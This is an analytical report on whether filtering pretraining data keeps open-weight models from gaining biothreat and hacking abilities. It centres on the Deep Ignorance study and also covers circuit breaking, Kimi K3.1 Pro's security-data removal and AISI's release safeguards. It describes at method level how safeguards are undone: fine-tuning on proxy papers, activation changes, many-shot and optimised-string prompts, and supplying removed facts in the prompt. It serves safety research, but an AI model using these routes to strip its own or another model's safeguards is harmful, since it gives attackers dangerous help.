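It also made a version without answer options, which left 1,076 questions after excluding 197 that only work when the options appear together. One excluded question, for example, asks why it is difficult to tell natural epidemics from deliberate attacks, and one of its options is "Both A and C", which means nothing by itself.

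In this version, the prompt contains only the question. A program calculates the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers as a continuation of the prompt, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. Because the four answers never appear together, the model can't compare them or eliminate the odd one out.

The program has to correct for length, because a longer answer's total probability is the product of more token probabilities. Suppose one answer has two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, and another has four tokens with a probability of 0.6 each. The total probabilities are 0.25 and about 0.13, so the short answer would score higher even though each token of the long one is more likely. The program averages over the tokens instead, which gives the long answer the higher score.

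The team measured general ability with four standard tests. MMLU has questions on 57 subjects, from law to physics. PIQA tests common sense about physical objects. In LAMBADA, the model must predict the last word of a passage, and in HellaSwag it must choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene.

### Scores before tampering

The table shows the scores of the finished models before anyone tried to restore their knowledge. Guessing would score 25% on either biology test. The last column is the average of the four general tests.

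| Model | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, no options | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered baseline | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Extra weak filter | 38.0% | 29.4% | 55.8% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Circuit breaking, no filter | 29.5% | 29.1% | 54.1% |
| Circuit breaking with latent adversarial training, no filter | 27.4% | 24.4% | 56.4% |

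On the questions without answer options, both main filters worked about as well as the test can measure, because neither filtered model did measurably better than guessing. With 1,076 questions, luck alone could easily move a guesser's score by two and a half points in either direction.

The multiple-choice results are weaker. The baseline scored 18 points above chance and the filtered models still scored 9 or 10 points above it, so the filters removed only about half of the advantage. With 868 questions, the remaining advantage is too large to be luck. O'Brien and colleagues' claim that their best filters reduced WMDP-Bio scores to near chance is true only of the questions without answer options.

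Some of the remaining advantage probably comes from good guessing. On the 405 questions that the team had excluded as too easy to guess, the model with the weak filter scored 57% and the one with the strong filter scored 49%. The 868 remaining questions may also contain clues, though milder ones, since the team kept a question if any of the three models got it wrong. The filtered models may also have worked out some answers from general biology, which the filter was not meant to remove, and the scores can't be used to tell this apart from guessing.

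The team also tested whether the filtered models scored lower because the filter had removed practice questions along with the biology, leaving them less used to multiple-choice tests. They gave the baseline and the model with the weak filter extra training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both improved by about two points and the gap between them stayed the same, so lack of practice doesn't explain the gap.

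Another limitation is that the baseline model was weak. It scored 43% on the harder multiple-choice questions, compared with 65% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an ordinary model that is only slightly larger. On the questions without options, a perfect filter could have lowered the baseline's score by only about 11 points. The study shows that filtering can keep a weak model from learning much about the filtered subject, which is probably easier than doing the same for a model trained on far more text.

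The extra weak filter deleted only about a ninth as much of the first-stage text as the main filters did, but it removed roughly 60% of the baseline's advantage on the questions without options. A small part of the training data therefore seems to account for most of the proxy knowledge. Removing the rest took a much broader filter, which also deleted a lot of harmless text.

### What filtering did to general ability

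UK AISI summarised the study as showing that filtering worked "without incurring significant performance costs". Scores on the four general tests support this. The strong filter lowered the average by half a point, mostly because the MMLU score fell by 1.7 points. The weak filter left the MMLU score almost unchanged and raised the average by nearly two points.

Nearly all of that rise came from LAMBADA, where the model with the weak filter scored seven points higher than the baseline. LAMBADA scores were very unstable in this study, so the rise doesn't mean that filtering improves a model. According to EleutherAI, the unfiltered model's score fell from 63% at the end of the first stage to 47% after the second. Without LAMBADA, the model with the weak filter has almost the same average as the baseline, and the model with the strong filter is about 0.8 points lower.

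O'Brien and colleagues concluded that developers should generally worry more about removing too little data than too much, because deleting nearly a tenth of the documents did so little damage. The general tests are limited evidence for that advice. Most of the text that the filter removed from academic papers was about medicine, public health and viruses, and very few of the test questions cover those subjects. The team found only a small effect on MMLU's school and college biology questions, which it scored separately, but it left the virology and medical genetics questions out of that check because they overlap too much with what the filter was meant to remove. The check therefore doesn't show how much the model lost in those subjects, which would matter to a vaccine researcher. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much data could affect a model in ways that standard tests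 don't detect.

### Comparison with circuit breaking

The team compared its filters with circuit breaking, used alone and with latent adversarial training. Circuit breaking scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful material. Overall, filtering did about as well as these methods.

Circuit breaking lowered scores on the multiple-choice questions more than filtering did. It brought the baseline's score down to 29.5%, or 27.4% with latent adversarial training, while neither main filter brought it below 34%. This may be because a filtered model can still read a question about viruses normally and use clues in the options. Circuit breaking interferes with the model's processing as soon as such a subject appears in the prompt, which probably makes the options harder to compare.

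On the questions without answer options, both main filters beat circuit breaking alone. The paper describes filtering as the best method overall on this test, but the strong filter tied with the combination of circuit breaking and latent adversarial training, at 24.4%.

Two kinds of prompt attack also gave mixed results. One put 16 solved example questions before the real one, and the filtered models resisted it less well than models with circuit breaking. The other added a string of text that the researchers had optimised to draw out correct answers to many different questions, and the filtered models resisted it better on average.

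Circuit breaking alone lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of general ability, by five points, but adding latent adversarial training recovered most of the loss. Developers can also combine circuit breaking with filtering. When the team applied circuit breaking to the model trained with the weak filter, its multiple-choice score fell from 34.0% to 25.5%, about the same as guessing.

Based on these scores alone, a developer would have little reason to choose filtering. Circuit breaking suppresses proxy knowledge about as well, and a developer can apply it to a finished model without repeating months of work on the training data. Filtering outperformed circuit breaking only when the team began changing the models' weights.

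## What the filtered models withstood and where they failed

*Deep Ignorance* reports that its filtered models held up well against attacks that changed their weights, but poorly against attacks that put the missing biology into the prompt.

### Fine-tuning on biology papers

In the main test, O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach the models what the filter had removed from their training data. They fine-tuned each model on WMDP's 24,453 papers containing biothreat proxy knowledge, which they split into about 80,000 passages. They went through the passages twice in batches of 16, which took 10,000 steps. The total was 305 million tokens, about half of which were repeats from the second pass.

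Some of these papers were the basis for the WMDP-Bio questions, so the training material suited the test unusually well. An attacker training on less relevant papers would probably have raised the scores more slowly, which makes the filtered models' resistance more impressive.

O'Brien and colleagues report that a model protected by circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small amount of fine-tuning. The filtered models' scores also rose, but they stayed noticeably below the unfiltered model's for all 10,000 steps. The paper shows these results as curves and doesn't list the final scores.

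The team counted filtering as tamper-resistant if a filtered model still scored below the unfiltered one after both went through the same fine-tuning. The fine-tuning also raised the unfiltered model's score, so a filtered model could reach the unfiltered model's original score and the filtering would still count as tamper-resistant.

The curves are also averages of four runs per model, two that adjusted all the weights and two that trained a small set of additional ones. A real attacker would keep the best run. O'Brien and colleagues tuned their attacks but acknowledge that other attacks would probably recover more.

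An outside team, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), has since questioned how much of the resistance comes from missing knowledge. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, they retested the study's own models. The filtered model had an advantage after a short attack, 45.3% against 60.0%, but it shrank or reversed when they rewrote the models in a mathematically equivalent form. They ran much shorter attacks than the original team and limit their conclusion to those runs. Still, their result means that slow recovery doesn't by itself prove that a model lacks the knowledge.

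### Fine-tuning on harmless text

The team repeated the test with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead of the biology papers. Circuit breaking again failed quickly, while the filtered models' biology scores did not change.

Fine-tuning on general encyclopedia articles gives better evidence than the main test that the filtered models lack the knowledge. Such articles teach a model very little specialist virology, so when the model with circuit breaking regained its score, the knowledge must already have been in its weights. The filtered models had the same fine-tuning and regained nothing, which suggests that they had little to regain. The main test, fine-tuning on biology papers, is less able to distinguish missing knowledge from suppressed knowledge, because the papers could either teach a model new facts or bring back old ones.

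A company that adapts a filtered model to its own documents is therefore unlikely to undo the safeguard by accident, though it might undo circuit breaking that way. Filtering also stops the least capable attackers, who have no specialist biology text but could still defeat circuit breaking.

### Attacks on internal activity

A user with the weights can also change a model's activations. The researchers searched for a change at five layers that would make a model answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied it while the model answered other questions.

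This attack worked surprisingly well against the filtered models on multiple-choice questions. It was the only tampering attack against which they were not the most resistant models. Circuit breaking with latent adversarial training held up better, as expected of a method designed to resist such changes. On questions without answer options, the attack failed against the filtered models, which held up better than the models with circuit breaking.

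O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack made the models better at multiple-choice tests in general, perhaps by helping them spot implausible options. If it had uncovered hidden biology knowledge, scores on questions without answer options should have risen too. The explanation is plausible because good guessing can help a lot on such tests, but the team offers it only as speculation.

### When the prompt contains the answer

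A filtered model lacks certain facts, but it can use them if someone gives it a passage containing them. This is the main weakness the study found.

To measure it, the researchers built a new test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write a question about each of 1,000 abstracts from the proxy papers. Experts were supposed to know the answer without the abstract, while non-experts were supposed to find the question hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The researchers also told Claude which letter the correct answer should have and asked it to avoid making that answer the longest.

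The test had two forms. In the closed-book form, the prompt contained only the question and its options, and the filtered model did little better than guessing. In the open-book form, the prompt also contained the abstract, and the filtered model scored almost as high as the unfiltered one. O’Brien and colleagues suggest that the small remaining gap arose because the unfiltered model could combine the abstract with knowledge from its training.

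The open-book form imitates a search tool that always finds the right page. Real searches also return irrelevant and contradictory pages, so in that respect the test makes the attack look too easy. It is also unclear how hard the questions were. The paper describes them as trivial for anyone with the abstract, but Claude was instructed to write questions that would also require deep understanding and solid background knowledge. Answering a question about one abstract is much easier than combining dozens of papers into a workable plan, so the test can't show what a stronger model would do with the same material.

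In 2025 the team thought this weakness would give attackers limited help, because a person who can find a passage can also read it without a model. Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work, has since changed his mind. Writing on the forum LessWrong in autumn 2026, O'Brien (2026) says the argument relied too much on the chatbots of the time. For example, he says he can write code himself but still gets enormous help from AI agents that automate his experiments.

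The comparison with biology is imperfect, because an agent can test its own code in seconds but needs a person to test a laboratory procedure. O'Brien's objection doesn't depend on the two fields being alike, though, because a model could help users apply a technical paper they have already found.

### Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model

Circuit breaking responds to a subject whether the model learned about it in training or read about it in the prompt. Filtered models with circuit breaking added resisted answering correctly even when the prompt included the abstract. The combination also withstood attacks that put solved example questions in the prompt or changed the model's activations better than filtering alone did. It improved resistance to fine-tuning only slightly, if at all.

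The researchers then combined two attacks, fine-tuning the models before giving them the open-book test, and every defence failed. This is probably because fine-tuning removes the circuit breaking and leaves an ordinary filtered model, which can use the information in the passage. Filtering and circuit breaking cover each other's weaknesses only while both are in place, and an attacker can remove the circuit breaking with little effort.

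This attack may not require specialist training data. Training on harmless Wikipedia text was enough to undo circuit breaking in the unfiltered model. If the same is true of a filtered model, the attacker needs relevant biology text only for the prompt, and a few pages may be enough.

A filtered model's ability to use supplied text could be an advantage for a closed-weight developer. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could connect its model to a database of sensitive biology for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers, and withhold the database from everyone else. A developer who publishes the weights can't control what people put in the prompt.

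### Teaching the model false biology

The *Deep Ignorance* team also tried teaching models false biology, hoping that this would make the true version harder to learn later. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier changed a model's beliefs by training it on invented documents.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrote the proxy papers in two ways. In the first version, it replaced numbers, technical terms and the names of organisms and chemicals with wrong ones that would look plausible to a non-expert. For example, the sample passage in its instructions describes the rod-shaped anthrax bacterium as cone-shaped. In the second version, it kept each paper's main subject but filled the text with misplaced school-level facts about the parts of a cell, making it close to nonsense. The team mixed these documents into the second stage of training.

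The false documents seemed to slow the models' learning slightly when the team later fine-tuned the models on real papers, but only on the multiple-choice questions. On the other tests, the false documents raised the biology scores more often than they lowered them. The team found no convincing evidence that the method improved on filtering alone.

O'Brien and colleagues offer two explanations. The false papers used the vocabulary of biology, which may have helped the models guess answers in biology tests. And because Claude rewrote each document separately, the errors differed from paper to paper, so the models had no consistent false account to learn. Some true biology may also have remained, since the instructions for the plausible version told Claude to leave common knowledge unchanged.

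If the first explanation is right, text full of errors can raise a model's score without teaching it anything true. Part of the filtered models' improvement in the main tampering test, where they were fine-tuned on real papers, may then also have come from better guessing, and their scores may overestimate how much biology they learned.

A later experiment used the removed documents more successfully. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on web text from which they had filtered medical documents. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that adjusted the weights to make some of the removed medical text less probable. This made the model worse at predicting real medical text without teaching it false medicine. In the largest model, undoing the safeguard took about 20 times as much fine-tuning as with filtering alone, and there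 was little damage to general ability.

### How much resistance is enough

The University of Oxford's press release said that filtering was "over ten times more effective" than the best earlier methods. The paper claims more narrowly that filtered models resist more than ten times as much fine-tuning. Attackers had consistently undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps, while the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one for 10,000 steps. The team's own comparison with circuit breaking also suggests that filtering is more resistant to fine-tuning.

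Another group found a similar ratio with a different method. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered out medical text and then measured how much fine-tuning the models needed to match the unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, filtering was up to ten times more robust than the unlearning method RMU.

But as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, a tenfold improvement on a very weak safeguard can still be a weak safeguard. Anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the computing power, code and skill to run many more, and a few thousand extra steps cost very little. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost roughly $100 at a rental price of a few dollars per chip per hour. The 305 million tokens they used were less than 0.06% of the 550 billion used to train the original model.

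How much fine-tuning a safeguard withstands also depends heavily on what counts as undoing it. The figures from Glarou and Jaggi's medical experiment are far lower than those from *Deep Ignorance*.

| Safeguard | Parameters | What the attacker had to achieve | Fine-tuning needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology filter | 6.9 billion | Match the test scores of an unfiltered model given the same fine-tuning | Not achieved after 305 million tokens |
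| Medicine filter | 1 billion | Predict medical text as well as the original unfiltered model | 0.10 million tokens |
| Medicine filter with suppression | 1 billion | Predict medical text as well as the original unfiltered model | 2.09 million tokens |

At the average length of the papers in the *Deep Ignorance* attack, 0.10 million tokens is about 16 papers. A model can get better at predicting medical text by picking up its style and common terms, so it can meet this standard long before it has learned many facts. Under the *Deep Ignorance* standard, a filtered model can learn a great deal and still fall short, because the unfiltered model it is compared with keeps improving. Neither standard shows how much fine-tuning would make a model useful to an attacker.

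In reply to their own objection, O'Brien and colleagues argue that good training data will be harder to get than computing power. WMDP cost $200,000, and they infer from this that an attacker's data might cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert time. Papers with dangerous content could be even harder to assemble than harmless substitutes.

The $200,000 is weak support for this, because it also paid for other subjects and for the test questions, which an attacker doesn't need for training. The biology papers came from PubMed, a public index of medical research, so the creators had to select them but not write them. But the most dangerous knowledge may never have appeared in a journal, in which case an attacker might not be able to get it with money alone. The researchers say the relationship between the effort of building a dangerous dataset and the effect of training on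 it is not well understood. They tested a single set of well-chosen papers, so their results don't show how an attacker would fare with a smaller or less carefully selected set.

If data is the main obstacle, filtering protects much better against attackers who lack it. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish resistance to tampering from robustness against it. They don't expect a filtered model to withstand unlimited fine-tuning on good data, but they hope resistance will be enough against "data-scarce actors". A government weapons programme has its own experts and documents, so it is unlikely to be short of data. People without data could also download a version that someone else had altered, as with models stripped of their refusals.

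By autumn 2026 O'Brien had become more pessimistic. He wrote that filtering alone is "insufficient" for open-weight models, because attackers can still fine-tune them or supply the information in a prompt. He also worried that the paper had painted "a too rosy picture". He thinks developers need methods that stop a model both from learning dangerous material and from reasoning about it when someone provides it, and that nobody yet knows how to build them. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models become more capable.

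When O'Brien first summarised the study on the forum in 2025, a commenter objected that a clever enough model could work out the missing knowledge from general physics, chemistry and biology, and that preventing this would mean removing the abilities that make the model useful. The models in the study are too weak to settle the question, because they would probably fail at such reasoning whether or not their training data had been filtered.

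### What the Oxford press release claimed

The study's results suggest that the filtered models began with little of the filtered knowledge and lagged behind an unfiltered model while acquiring it. Their scores rose when the team fine-tuned them on biology papers, and with an abstract in the prompt they answered nearly as well as the unfiltered model. They also kept their general ability and much of their ordinary biology, which gave them a basis for learning more. This evidence doesn't support a claim as strong as the one Stephen Casper of the institute made in the University of Oxford's press release, that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training.

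The press release's headline also says that filtering stops open models "from performing dangerous tasks", but the study set no such tasks. Its questions tested only factual knowledge, not whether a model could plan an experiment or help someone whose experiment had failed. The models in the main tests were also small, text-only and weak even without a filter, so the unfiltered one may not have been much help to an attacker. If so, the filter lowered a test score without removing much real danger, and the study can't show how much danger the same filter would remove from a model capable enough to be a threat.

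## Whether filtering works for larger models and other subjects

*Deep Ignorance* tested filtering on one subject and one model size. Attempts to filter out toxic text have gone much worse, and Anthropic and OpenAI got opposite results when they filtered their own training data.

### Knowledge and tendencies

In 2025 two teams, Maini and colleagues and Li and colleagues, trained language models of under 2 billion parameters on data with toxic and other harmful text removed. They then gave the models safety training. According to O'Brien and colleagues, both teams found that these models were sometimes easier to attack with prompts than models trained on unfiltered data and then given safety training.

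Both teams suspected that a model sometimes needs to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) summarises one version of this argument, which is that pretraining on toxic text improves a model's internal representations and so makes toxic behaviour easier to remove in later training. For instance, a model pretrained on text without insults may have no clear internal pattern for insults that later training could suppress.

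O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering worked well for biology, so they narrowed this explanation, proposing that it applies to tendencies but not to precise knowledge. A tendency is a general style of response, such as rudeness or a willingness to attempt any request, and a model can show it without knowing any particular fact. Knowledge of how to alter a virus is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents. A developer can find and remove most of those documents, but could not remove every text in which one person does what another asks.

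A third study from 2025, by Lee and colleagues, supports the claim about knowledge. They trained new models from scratch to imitate the outputs of models that had been through unlearning. The suppressed knowledge was missing from those outputs, so the new models had little chance to learn it. They resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, but they had at most 500 million parameters and the attempts lasted at most 500 steps.

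O'Brien and colleagues tested the claim about tendencies on two of Maini's 1.7-billion-parameter models, one trained on unfiltered data and the other on data without toxic and harmful text. The attacks included prompts containing examples of compliance, changes to the models' activations, and fine-tuning for five passes (1,218 steps) over 3,900 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. GPT-4o then graded the models' answers to 250 other harmful requests.

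On average, the filtered models resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than the unfiltered ones, and they were much more vulnerable to prompts containing examples. Circuit breaking worked on these models, although fine-tuning had quickly undone it in the biology tests. The team also tried training the models to answer harmful requests with plausible but useless instructions, but this had little effect.

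These results fit the distinction between knowledge and tendencies, but they could also have other explanations. Maini's models were a quarter the size of those in *Deep Ignorance* and were trained differently, so the studies differed in more than the kind of text removed. The grader also gave credit both for attempting to comply and for correct, specific answers, so the scores reflect knowledge as well as willingness. A cleaner test would be to filter the same dataset once for a subject and once for a tendency, train a model on each version, and attack both models in the same way.

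In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford removed medical text before pretraining and found that a model that knew little medicine could still learn to refuse medical questions. It also generalised from refusal training better than an unfiltered model did. The problem that Maini and Li found with toxicity therefore doesn't seem to carry over to technical subjects.

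Casper and colleagues, citing a 2025 study by Wei and colleagues, conclude that filtering out a whole field of science or engineering can give lasting protection, but filtering out a niche topic does not. This fits less well with the idea that knowledge is easy to remove because few documents contain it, which implies that niche topics should be the easiest to remove. One possible explanation is that a model trained on everything around a niche topic can quickly relearn the missing part or infer it. If so, how much of the surrounding field a developer removes may matter as much as whether the target is knowledge or a tendency.

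### Filtering by token and the effect of scale

Rathi and Radford also provide the best published evidence on scale. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. They compared deleting whole documents, as *Deep Ignorance* did, with filtering individual tokens.

A document filter can remove a dangerous paragraph only by deleting the whole document that contains it. If the document stays in, the model may learn something from even a short passage. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from fragments quoted in English documents.

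A token filter uses a classifier to check each token and flag those to be filtered. In one version, the flagged tokens stay in the model's input, but the training program doesn't adjust the weights to make them more probable. In the other, called removal, a placeholder also replaces the flagged tokens in the input. The researchers varied the strictness of both kinds of filter in models of 521 million parameters, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering did less damage to the models' ability in biology.

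To measure the effect of scale, Rathi and Radford calculated a compute slowdown. They measured how badly a filtered model predicts medical text, then estimated how much computing an unfiltered model would need to do equally badly. The slowdown is the filtered model's computing divided by the unfiltered model's. For the largest models it was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with token removal, and it grew with model size under both methods.

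The figure of 7,000 is probably rough. The models in the study span a factor of about 100 in training compute, so the ratio seems to depend on extending the trend to unfiltered models smaller than any in the study. But other tests also showed a large effect. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. When the models answered common health questions in their own words, token filtering made the answers ten times less correct, while document filtering had a smaller effect.

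Larger filtered models can know more than smaller ones even as the slowdown grows. Suppose an unfiltered model's error falls in proportion to C<sup>−a</sup>, where C is the computing used in training, and a filtered model's error falls more slowly, as C<sup>−b</sup>. Ignoring constants, the filtered model does as well as an unfiltered one trained with C<sup>b/a</sup>, so the slowdown is C<sup>1−b/a</sup>. If b is half of a, then 100 times as much computing makes the slowdown 10 times larger, but the filtered model still improves as much as an unfiltered model would with 10 times as much computing.

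An attacker cares about what a filtered model can do, not how much better an unfiltered version would have been. Filtering can therefore look more effective as models get larger, even while the filtered models become more useful for harm. Rathi and Radford's largest model is also only about a quarter of the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*, so their trend is weak evidence about models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

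### Missed documents and the cost of filtering

Every filter misses some of the documents it should remove, and this could matter more in larger models. In a test, the keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of documents containing biothreat proxy knowledge. If about 1% of the study's 410 million web pages contained such knowledge, the list would have missed roughly 80,000 of them. At the same rates, it would miss about 800,000 in ten times as much text. Larger models may also learn more from each document, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether these models therefore need more extensive filtering.

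A developer can set the filter to remove anything slightly suspicious, though this also removes more harmless text. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier can work well this way if the developer has enough computing power for pretraining.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes selective gradient masking, a method that depends less on finding every unwanted document than filtering does. The training program reserves part of the network for the unwanted subject and directs what the model learns from labelled documents into that part. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. In an experiment that aimed to remove one language from a model trained on stories in two, unlabelled examples of that language also mostly changed the reserved weights. Setting those weights to zero therefore removed much of what the model had learned from text that the classifier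 had missed.

The researchers also tried to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. Their method gave a better balance between removing biology and keeping other knowledge than two data filters did. The weaker filter removed only biology articles, and the stricter one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Wikipedia is tiny compared with the training data of a leading model, so this is an early result.

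Developers with a lot of computing power may also be less willing to give up text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* examined filters that select for quality, not safety, and found that when text is scarce and computing power is plentiful, training on unfiltered data can work best. Such a developer would probably lose very little from a safety filter that removes 1% of the data, but would lose more from one as broad as the main filters in *Deep Ignorance*.

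### Opposite results at Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used classifiers to find and remove documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data. Casper and colleagues say the experiment succeeded and significantly reduced the models' knowledge of biological risks. Rathi and Radford also describe this kind of filtering as highly effective, though Rathi works at Anthropic.

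Casper and colleagues report that Wallace and colleagues found OpenAI's filtering for gpt-oss to be ineffective. O'Brien has said that this is hard to reconcile with his own results and Anthropic's.

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI's filter was too narrow. Even in *Deep Ignorance*, the narrowest filter left a good part of the targeted knowledge in place, and OpenAI said it had only partly filtered out biological material. Casper and colleagues suspect that a filter's details matter a great deal, but developers often leave them out of their documentation.

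Size may also have played a part. The larger gpt-oss model has about 17 times as many parameters as the *Deep Ignorance* models and trained on far more text, so it had more chances to learn from documents the filter missed. It was also much better at reasoning. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which language models inferred facts that no single training document stated, such as the identity of an unnamed city from its distances to several known ones. A model trained on enough ordinary microbiology may similarly be able to infer some of what a filter removed.

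The tests may also explain some of the difference. Filtering works best when a model can't look anything up, as in most of the *Deep Ignorance* tests. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss web access, so it could find facts that a filter had removed.

If the filter was too narrow, OpenAI could get better results by removing more data. But if gpt-oss could infer the missing facts or look them up, a broader filter would help less, and less still with each more capable model. The published evidence isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. One way to find out would be to apply the same filter to models of several sizes and test each with and without web access.

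Developers also use the word "filtering" for different things. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described a safety filter that removed sexually explicit material, personal data and duplicated text. The developer left filtering for specific harms to future work. A company that says it filtered its data for safety therefore may not have removed any dangerous technical knowledge.

### Why hacking is the hard case

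Few chatbot users need to know how to make a virus more infectious, so a developer can remove such material from the training data without losing many customers. Hacking material is harder to filter because attackers and defenders need most of the same knowledge. An engineer fixing a flaw in how a program handles memory, for example, has to understand how someone could exploit it. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit harmful abilities this closely tied to beneficial ones.

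Hacking is also hard to class as either knowledge or a tendency, because much of it is skill. A model that can read unfamiliar code, guess what is wrong with it and test the guess can look for flaws without having read about a particular kind of attack. It also gets quick feedback, since an exploit either works or fails. A filter that removed articles about hacking would leave this skill in place, and a filter that removed code would destroy the coding ability that many customers pay for.

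O'Brien hoped in 2025 that researchers could remove offensive hacking knowledge and leave ordinary software engineering intact. He thought this might well be difficult, but he had expected biology to be difficult too.

### The hacking data removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Developers rarely publish results with and without the removal of hacking data, but Moonshot AI did so for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more training after pretraining. Andreas Maier writes in a newsletter summary of the announcement that Moonshot AI noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as this later training increased.

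Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in the mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning that followed. Mid-training is a stage between pretraining and the final training, and developers often use more specialised material for it. For the open-weight release, the company removed the security-related data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

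The removal limited how much further training on security K3.1 Pro received, whereas *Deep Ignorance* tested the filtering of pretraining data. Moonshot had already pretrained Kimi K3, and whatever that model had learned about hacking was still in its weights when work on K3.1 Pro began. The removal therefore could not make K3.1 Pro ignorant of hacking.

Moonshot measured the effect with an unpublished test based on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the program, its source code and a short hint, and has to write an exploit that can run any code with the software's usual protections on. It succeeds if any of three attempts works. Constantin reports the scores for four models.

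| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The version trained with the security data gained 57.2 percentage points over Kimi K3, and the released version, trained without it, gained 47.7. Removing the data therefore prevented only about a sixth of the improvement. The rest must have come from general training, from security material that the filter missed, or from better use of what the model had learned in pretraining. Each of these explanations suggests that a developer can't keep a strong coding model weak at hacking just by leaving security data out of the late stages of training.

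Even the 9.5-point difference is uncertain. All four scores are possible with as few as 21 tasks, with 7, 17, 18 and 19 solved. If the test has 21 tasks, the model solved two fewer after the removal, which could easily be luck. A test of 42 or 63 tasks would make the result somewhat more reliable.

Allowing three attempts may also hide part of the effect. If all the tasks were equally hard and each attempt were independent, the two versions of K3.1 Pro would succeed on about 54% and 43% of single attempts. That difference would matter to someone attacking a live target, where a failed attempt could alert the defenders, but much less to someone testing exploits on a private copy of the software.

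Moonshot's own figures support only a modest reduction, and O'Brien has complained that headlines such as AsiaOne's left this out. Moonshot said it did not want an open-weight release to push the limits of hacking ability, which is a narrower aim than making the model safe. It also said that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed-weight models that had been public for at least three months.

No published test shows whether fine-tuning restores the lost ability. There is good reason to expect that it would, because the model kept what it learned in pretraining, and the text and exercises that Moonshot left out probably resemble material anyone can find online. But OpenAI's training of gpt-oss on hacking challenges hardly raised its score, so adding such tasks doesn't guarantee an improvement. Reinforcement learning on a model as large as K3.1 Pro would also cost far more than the small fine-tuning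 runs that undo refusals.

The answer matters less than it would for a model that was poor at hacking, because the released model already solves 81% of the tasks on this test without any changes. Moonshot's unreleased version, which gives a rough idea of what a well-funded attacker could gain by putting the security data back, solves only 9.5 percentage points more.

In December 2026, the institute found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed comparably to Claude Mythos 5 on three simulated networks. Faisal reports that the institute tested the model as released. Even with security data removed from its training, the model could attack some defended networks by itself. The test doesn't show whether the removal weakened the model, because the institute did not test the version trained with the security data, which might have done better.

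The two tests also measure different skills. Moonshot tested how well models write exploits for known flaws, which AISI left out of its December tests. General training as an agent probably helps a model on AISI's networks even if the training data contain nothing about security. AISI would need Moonshot's unreleased version to measure how the removal affected performance on those networks. It would need to fine-tune the released version to measure how well the removal withstands tampering, and it can do that without Moonshot's permission.

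O'Brien worries that companies will treat filtering as a robust solution. By autumn 2026 he thought developers of open-weight models had barely begun to invest even in this simple and limited method, and had neglected harder research on safeguards that would survive tampering. He still values open-weight models because outsiders can use them for safety research, but he fears that developers will put their own future at risk if they don't start work on such safeguards immediately.

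## What the research implies for decisions about release

Neither refusal training nor data filtering reliably stops a published model from giving harmful help, and a developer can't take the weights back. The decision to publish therefore matters more than any single safeguard. AISI's August 2025 post listed eleven methods developers can use before, during and after a release.

### The institute's list of methods

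AISI sorted the methods into changes to the model itself, tools shipped alongside it, and procedures. Some of the limits in the last column come from later research.

| Group | Method | What it can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Training data curation | Keep a model from learning much of a dangerous subject | Stop users from teaching the model the subject or supplying the facts in a prompt |
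| Model | Tamper-resistant fine-tuning | Suppress abilities in a finished model | Withstand more than a little adversarial fine-tuning |
| Model | Model provenance | Help identify a model and its descendants | Prevent misuse, or survive every attempt at removal |
| Tools | Data provenance | Mark a model's output, so that researchers can study how it spreads | Stop users from removing the marks |
| Tools | Monitoring and intervention | Prevent accidents and hinder unskilled users | Work when the user switches it off |
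| Procedures | Full-access audits | Estimate what a modified model could do | Reduce the risk, unless the developer acts on the result |
| Procedures | Transparency and documentation | Help outsiders study a model and its effects | Constrain users |
| Procedures | Staged deployment | Reveal problems before full publication | Expose attackers who wait for the weights |
| Procedures | Identity checks ("know your customer") | Limit early access to known people | Control anything after publication |
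| Procedures | Pulling and replacing a model | Slow its spread | Remove existing copies |
| Procedures | Not publishing the weights | Avoid many of the risks of open release | Preserve the benefits of open release |

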